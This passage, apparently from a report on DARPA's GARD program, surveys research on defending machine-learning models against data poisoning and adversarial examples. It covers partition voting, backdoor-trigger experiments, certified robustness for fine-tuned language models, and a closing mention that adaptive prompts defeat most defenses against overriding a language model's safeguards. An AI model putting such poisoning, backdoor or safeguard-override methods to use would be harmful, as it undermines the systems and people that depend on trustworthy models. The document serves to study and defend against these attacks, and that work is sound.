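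*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and Karbasi, 2022) proves a related theorem about an attacker who can replace a share η of the training examples. The lowest error rate a learner can guarantee is proportional to η times the VC dimension of the class of rules it chooses from. The VC dimension, a measure of the class's flexibility, is the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. More flexible classes also need more clean data, so the theorem, like the conjecture, implies that learners that need more data tolerate less poisoning. But the theorem concerns worst-case error rates for a class of rules, while the conjecture concerns a single input in a particular task, so neither proves the other.

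That theorem assumes that some rule in the class fits the clean data perfectly. When no rule does, Hanneke and colleagues showed that an attack can force any deterministic learner to make at least twice the error of the best rule in the class. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) showed that randomized learners can do better, with an added error that grows as the square root of the product of η and the VC dimension.

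### Larger datasets and defenses without proofs

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tried partition voting on 1.28 million ImageNet pictures, shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. Computation was less of an obstacle than they had feared. They made each network narrower as the number of parts grew, so training all 16 models took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for a single large one, although classifying the test set took at least five times as long. The problem was accuracy, which fell from 52.5% with a single model to 35.9% with three parts and 18.3% with sixteen. With sixteen parts, the defender therefore loses about two thirds of the accuracy in return for certified protection against at most eight inserted pictures.

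In practice, partition voting can stop larger attacks than it is guaranteed to stop, because one poisoned example is rarely enough to corrupt a whole model. Wang and Feizi put a black square in the middle of some training pictures and gave them all the same wrong label. With 32 poisoned pictures, the backdoor worked on 70% of test images against a single model and on 23% against sixteen voting models. With 384, it worked on more than 97% in both cases. A single-pixel trigger was harder to learn, and with 1,281 poisoned pictures, partition voting cut its success rate from 67% to 0.4%.

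Wang and Feizi attributed this extra protection to what they call poisoning overfitting. Each part of the split data has about the same percentage of poison as the whole, but a model that sees only a few poisoned pictures may memorize them without learning to recognize the trigger in other pictures. An attacker could remove this protection by designing poisons that generalize from very few examples, and the certificate does not rule that out.

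Other GARD researchers worked on defenses that keep the training set whole. Strong data augmentation blends pictures together or pastes pieces of one onto another, which can disrupt the tuned patterns that many poisons depend on. Adversarial training against poisons creates new poisoned examples during training and teaches the model to answer correctly despite them. These methods avoid the accuracy lost to partitioning, but the only evidence for them is that particular attacks failed, and the thirteen broken evasion defenses show that such evidence can be unreliable. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the success of many poisoning attacks depends heavily on how the test is set up. Uncertified defenses also don't clearly outperform certified ones. A 2022 benchmark by Baracaldo and colleagues, which Wang and Feizi cite, found partition voting and Finite Aggregation fairly effective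 compared with other defenses, against attacks with either wrong or correct labels.

The certificates are also pessimistic because they let the attacker use every allowed change against each test image separately, whereas a real attacker has to choose one poisoned training set for all of them. The difference was small where Wang and colleagues could measure it. Against one insertion or deletion on CIFAR-10, partition voting certified 67.9% of images individually and kept at least 68.8% accuracy with any one poisoned training set. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the gap may be larger for attackers who only want to lower overall accuracy, since one poisoned example in a part of the partition often does little harm.

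### Can a learner guarantee that its answer is right?

A partition certificate shows that poisoning did not change an answer, but not that the answer is correct. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022), funded by the GARD award to the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, presents learners that give a label and a corruption level for each input. The label is guaranteed to be correct if the attacker has corrupted no more than that share of the training data and the true rule belongs to a class of rules chosen in advance.

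The method relies on the fact that the true rule fits every example the attacker left alone. Suppose a spam filter is classifying a message. The best rule that calls it spam disagrees with 1% of the training examples, and the best rule that calls it legitimate disagrees with 6%. If the attacker corrupted less than 6% of the data, the true rule disagrees with less than 6% of the examples, so it must call the message spam. Balcan and colleagues also proved that no learner can do essentially better, because when two rules both fit the data well enough but disagree about an input, an attacker can make the evidence for them indistinguishable.

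This is a much stronger guarantee than stability, which even a classifier that labels every input "cat" would have. However, the learner has to find the best-fitting rule for each possible answer. This can be done efficiently for some simple classes of rules, such as straight-line boundaries between well-behaved clouds of data, but it is very hard in general. A large deep network can also often memorize the whole training set and still give a new input either label, in which case both answers fit perfectly and the learner can guarantee nothing. The result is most useful for problems where there is good reason to believe that a simple rule exists.

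### Certified defenses in 2025 and 2026

Some recent work certifies ordinary training, without partitioning the data. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) analyzes the training process and presents this approach as a complement to voting. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) turns training into an optimization problem whose solution shows whether an attack within the threat model can succeed. An exact answer is better than a cautious bound, but problems of this type can take exponentially long to solve, so the method is unlikely to be used on large networks.

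*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) generalizes other researchers' earlier use of randomized smoothing against backdoors. Rose and Oprea do not acknowledge GARD. Their threat model sets separate limits on the number of poisoned examples, the change to each picture, the change to each label and the size of the trigger on the test picture. The defender trains many models, each on a small random sample of the training set, with noise added to the pictures and sometimes to the labels. The defender also adds noise to the test picture. An attack shifts the probabilities of the resulting noisy datasets. The framework bounds this shift using f-divergences, which measure how far apart two probability distributions are, and then checks whether a shift of that size could overturn the models' vote.

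The method lets a defender combine limits and types of noise without deriving a new proof each time. With 2% of the training set poisoned, it kept over 45% certified accuracy at telling handwritten 1s from 7s, while an older smoothing method fell to zero above 0.5%. But a classifier that always answered "1" would be right, and certifiably unchanged, on about half of such a test, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. The guarantee also covered only tiny triggers, about the size of turning one black pixel white. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, the only two datasets they used, and they list the need to train so many models among the method's limitations.

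Language models look more promising at first. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) split 50,000 fine-tuning examples into 500 parts and trained a small language model on each to choose the right software tool for a request. In the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples (0.5% of the data) to make the models choose a different valid tool, which is almost the maximum of 250. The models picked the right tool 67% of the time, up from 40% without fine-tuning. Each answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor instead of 0.3, though running the models in parallel would remove most of the delay.

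Longer answers are harder to protect, because changing one word affects every word after it. Ghitu and Wicker also split a set of human preference data into 20 parts. With one poisoned example, plain partition voting guaranteed that about the first six tokens (words or pieces of words) of an answer would stay the same. With nine poisoned examples, it guaranteed half a token or less on average. Guarantees against one particular harmful answer lasted longer, since the attacker then has to win the vote for specific words.

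The tool-choosing models probably did so much better than the CIFAR-10 models because their earlier training had covered most of what the task required. A hundred examples were enough to teach each one the task, and the Lethal Dose Conjecture allows a large certificate when so few are needed. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) also certifies models that adapt to a new task from a few examples. But these guarantees cover only the data used for adaptation and assume that the original model is sound. That model was trained on a vast amount of text, much of it from the open web, where anyone can publish a poisoned page. To certify even 250 insertions at that stage by partition voting, a developer would have to train at least 500 models from scratch, each on about 0.2% of the text, and run all of them for every answer.

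## Can a defense be trained to resist attacks it has not seen, or to detect them?

Adversarial training teaches a model to withstand altered versions of its training images. This helps only if the model can also withstand altered versions of new images, and DARPA wanted it to withstand new kinds of attack as well. GARD researchers in Chicago worked on the first problem with proofs, and a team at Maryland worked on the second with experiments.

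### Why one robust model can fail

As in the poisoning theorems, the learner chooses a rule from a fixed class, and the class's VC dimension, d, measures its flexibility. For straight lines that divide a plane, d is 3, because they can label three points in every possible way but never four. In ordinary learning, the learner can choose the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples, and the number of examples it needs grows roughly in proportion to d.

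Robust empirical risk minimization follows the same procedure, but counts a training example as a mistake if the classifier mislabels any permitted alteration of it. Adversarial training is an imperfect version of this, because its attack algorithm can miss the worst alteration.

In 2019, before DARPA's award to the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago began, Omar Montasser, Steve Hanneke and Nathan Srebro proved that the robust procedure can fail even when d is 1. They constructed a class of rules and a set of permitted alterations for which every proper learner, meaning one that must output a single rule from the class, fails however many examples it is given. They also proved that one improper learner, which can output something else such as a majority vote over several rules, always succeeds if d is finite.

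But their learner might need a very large amount of data. The bound on the data required grew with d multiplied by the dual VC dimension, d*, which reverses the roles of rules and points. It is the largest number of rules for which each possible combination of answers is produced by some point. d* can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1. For d = 10 that is 2,047, so the data requirement could scale with 10 × 2,047, or about 20,000.

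Two follow-up papers acknowledge the institute's GARD award. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2020), in *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning*, showed how to build a robust learner from an ordinary one. Their method adds every permitted alteration of every training example to the training set, then uses boosting, which trains one model after another and gives more weight to the examples that earlier models got wrong. The number of training runs grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of permitted alterations, and they proved that for any such method it must grow at least as fast as the logarithm.

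The number of possible alterations is so large that even its logarithm is large. Under the 8-step limit, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture can take up to 17 levels, so the number of alterations can have 3,780 digits. Its base-2 logarithm is about 12,600, and the square of that is about 158 million. The basic method also has to list all the alterations, which no computer could do, so the result mainly shows what is possible in principle.

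Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, found a further weakness in adversarial training. Their example has many pairs of points, one positive and one negative, with a third point midway between each pair. The attacker can move only one point in each pair to the midpoint, and a coin flip determines which one. A learner that sees only the alterations of its training examples, as in adversarial training, has no information about the coin flips for other pairs, so it can only guess how to label their midpoints. Given a full description of what the attacker can do, a learner would need no training examples, because it could look up which point in each pair can move.

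Adversarial training belongs to the first kind, which they call local learners. However, the class of rules in this example has infinite VC dimension. When the VC dimension d is finite, they conjectured that the amount of data a robust learner needs should grow only with d, not d*.

### How voting solves the problem

*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, August 2026) gave the proof, using bagging, a standard technique from the 1990s. The learner draws many random samples from its training set, allowing repeats, and runs robust empirical risk minimization on each. The final classifier is a majority vote over the resulting rules. If some rule in the class is perfectly robust, the share of new examples that an attacker can get misclassified is at most proportional to d/n, where n is the number of training examples.

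Bagging works because the rules tend to have different weaknesses. A single robust minimizer may have a weak spot near almost every new picture, and an attacker who can examine the rule will find it. To beat a vote, the attacker needs one alteration that fools at least half of the rules. If 100 rules each misread a stop sign under a different alteration, any one of those alterations fools only one rule, and the other 99 outvote it.

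Montasser's proof shows that shared weak spots are rare. Suppose the attacker has to choose one alteration for each possible picture before seeing the training data. Labeling the altered pictures is an ordinary learning problem, with a VC dimension no larger than d. Every robust minimizer correctly labels the altered versions of its training examples, so by the ordinary theory it mislabels only about d/n of new altered pictures on average. This holds for any choice of alterations, even if the attacker chooses the one that fools the largest share of minimizers for each picture. So for most pictures, even that alteration fools only a small share of minimizers.

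With d = 10 and a target of 1% robust error, the new bound is 1,000 examples and the old one about 2 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. This comparison favors the new result as much as possible because it uses the maximum d*, and d* is often much smaller. For linear boundaries, d* equals d, and researchers already had a bound that scales with d, up to logarithms, for attacks limited by an ℓp norm.

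Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently reached the same result a month later by a different proof. In their proof, a coin flip decides whether each training example goes into a given sample. If the voters trained without an example can be fooled on it, at least half of them err on the same altered version, while every voter trained with the example gets that version right. The errors therefore reveal which examples a voter missed. But rules from a class with small d can produce only a limited number of error patterns, so the errors cannot reveal much. It follows that if each example is left out in turn, the vote can be fooled on at most 60d of them, however large the training set is. For d = 10, that guarantees an average robust error of at most 1% with 60,000 examples.

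They also found the optimal rate when labels are noisy or no rule in the class is perfect. Their learner's robust error then exceeds that of the best rule by at most an amount proportional to the square root of d/n. A simple majority vote is too crude here, so the learner uses separate data to decide what share of the votes a label needs. Montasser's bound has an extra logarithmic factor. In both settings, the worst-case data requirement matches that of ordinary learning, apart from constants, though robustness can still require more examples for particular kinds of data.

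The results offer no protection against an unforeseen type of attack, because the learner has to know what the attacker can do to each training example. The vote may also need many models. Montasser proved that for every d there are classes for which any learner that runs robust minimization fewer than 2^(d+1) − 1 times can fail, even with unlimited data. That means at least 2,047 models for d = 10 and about 2 million for d = 20. In ordinary learning, a vote over three models is enough for the optimal rate.

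The bounds are also uninformative for large neural networks. A network that can fit 50,000 training pictures with any labels has a VC dimension of at least 50,000, so d/n is at least 1 and the bound allows an error rate of 100%. Nobody can carry out exact robust minimization on such a network either. Still, bagging is easy to try with ordinary adversarial training. Adversarially trained networks often suffer from robust overfitting, in which further training improves robustness on the training pictures but worsens it on new ones. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest testing whether bagging would reduce this overfitting.

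### Training against what people cannot see

The Maryland team tried to make the threat model broad enough to include attacks nobody had thought of. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) argued that a defense should resist every alteration too subtle for people to notice. The paper lists GARD's solicitation among its funding sources.

No formula gives the exact visual difference between two pictures, so Perceptual Adversarial Training (PAT) uses an approximation called LPIPS. LPIPS feeds both pictures through a neural network, records the activity in the network's layers, and measures the distance between the two records. Shifting a picture by one pixel can greatly change many brightness values, but it changes this distance much less. PAT is adversarial training with a limit on LPIPS distance instead of ℓp distance. The LPIPS network can be a separate network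 or the classifier itself.

To check the LPIPS measure, the researchers showed online workers pairs of original and altered pictures, each for one second, and asked whether the two were the same. The average LPIPS distance for an attack correlated closely with how often people noticed the change (r = 0.94). They also used the answers to set the strengths of different attacks so that all were about equally visible.

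They then tested PAT against five attacks it had not trained on. Two were the usual ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. The others altered the picture's JPEG representation, moved pixels slightly, or shifted colors. The table shows accuracy, in percent, on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The last column gives the share of pictures the model classified correctly under all five attacks.

| Attack used in training | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | JPEG | Moved pixels | Colors | All five |
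|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| ℓ∞ | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 |
| ℓ2 | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 |
| One of the five, at random | 78.6 | 38.3 | 26.4 | 61.3 | 1.4 | 32.5 | 0.9 |
| Perceptual (PAT) | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 |

The ℓ∞ row illustrates DARPA's complaint about adversarial training. That model kept 55.7% accuracy against the attack it was trained on and less than 5% against two others. PAT was never the best against an attack that another model had trained on, but its accuracy did not fall that low against any attack. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute this to the fact that equally visible attacks have similar LPIPS distances but can have very different ℓp distances. An ℓp limit wide enough to cover all of them would ruin accuracy.

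The advantage was smaller on CIFAR-10, where the team could run a stronger competing method that trained against the worst of four attacks at each step. That method kept 21.4% accuracy under all four attacks, compared with 21.9% for the version of PAT that measures similarity with its own classifier. The version of PAT that uses a separate network reached 27.8%, but its accuracy on unaltered pictures was only 71.6%, compared with 84.0% for the competing method. PAT was trained without any of the four attacks and in about a quarter of the time.

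PAT's robustness is also supported only by experiments, not proof, and PAT is weakest against an attack within its own threat model. The researchers designed a new attack that searches for the most damaging image within the LPIPS limit, and it cut the best model's accuracy to 2.4% on ImageNet-100 and 9.8% on CIFAR-10. PAT trains on a faster, weaker version of this attack. GARD's rule against inventing attacks for their own sake would have been a poor guide here, because testing with only the five published attacks would have made the model look far safer than it was.

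PAT broadened adversarial training to cover many subtle alterations, but its threat model excludes changes that people can easily see. It therefore doesn't cover a sticker on a stop sign, the physical attack DARPA used to introduce the program.

Later tests with more attacks were discouraging. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths. Average robustness had improved, but every model did worse than random guessing against the worst attack. The attacks on any fixed list also stop being unforeseen once developers use the list to choose between models.

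### Is it easier to detect an attack than to resist it?

A model that detects an attack could refuse to answer instead of finding the right label. DARPA would not fund work on detection alone. During the program, Florian Tramèr proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) that a robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier for attacks half as large, which suggests that the gap in difficulty between the two is smaller than it seems.

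Suppose a model labels a clean picture correctly without raising an alarm, and for every picture within 8 brightness steps of it, the model either gives the same label or raises an alarm. An attacker then changes the clean picture by up to 4 steps. The defender searches all pictures within 4 steps of the altered one until the model accepts one without an alarm, and uses its label. The search must succeed because the clean picture is among them. Any picture it finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 steps from the clean one, so its label must be correct.

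The search would take far too long to run, so practical detectors may still exist where practical robust classifiers do not. Tramèr used the theorem to check published claims. The reported results for 11 of 13 detection defenses would imply a classifier far more robust than any known. Such a classifier might exist, but much more likely the detectors had not been tested against a strong enough attack.

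A learner can also refuse to answer when it can't prove its answer correct. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023), which the Chicago award helped fund, presents a learner that gives each input a label and a radius, or abstains. The label is guaranteed to be correct for the original input if the attacker changed that input by less than the radius and the true rule belongs to the chosen class of rules, whereas an ordinary certificate guarantees only that the label would not change.

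The learner considers every rule in the class that fits all the training examples. The true rule must be one of them. If all these rules give the same label to every picture within some radius of the one received, the original picture has that label too, provided it lies within that radius. If the rules disagree about the received picture itself, the learner abstains. Balcan and colleagues proved that no learner with this kind of guarantee can give a larger radius for any input.

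An attacker can still try to push a picture into a region where the rules disagree, forcing the learner to abstain. The researchers bounded how often this could work for linear boundaries and well-behaved data scaled to have a variance of 1 in every direction. If the attacker can move each input by 0.05, the learner still guarantees the right label with a radius of 0.05 on at least 80% of inputs, minus a term that shrinks as the training set grows. For inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, making that term small takes on the order of 3,072², or about 9 million, training examples, ignoring constant factors.

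How to run the method efficiently on neural networks is still an open question. A learner that chooses among very flexible networks would probably abstain on almost all inputs, just as the similar learner for poisoned data could guarantee nothing with such networks.

### How robust are defenses without proofs?

Most uncertified defenses from this period did badly against attacks designed for them, as the thirteen defenses broken in 2020 had suggested. In their 2026 survey, Hanneke and Shaeiri write that adversarial training "has arguably achieved the greatest practical success". Its results have improved steadily under the standard test, which uses an 8-step limit on CIFAR-10 and a strong set of automated attacks. In 2020, Laidlaw and colleagues measured 49.0% accuracy for ordinary adversarial training and 52.5% for a refined version. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment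 Studies*, by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, reported about 74% in 2024.

They predicted that larger models and more data would bring slow gains, leveling off near 90%. They estimated that people would level off at about the same point, because some 8-step changes to these tiny pictures alter what they show. The remaining gap to human performance would then be about 16 points, but only for this threat model.

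Defenses for language models have followed the same pattern. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve recent defenses against prompts designed to override a model's safeguards or instructions. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.
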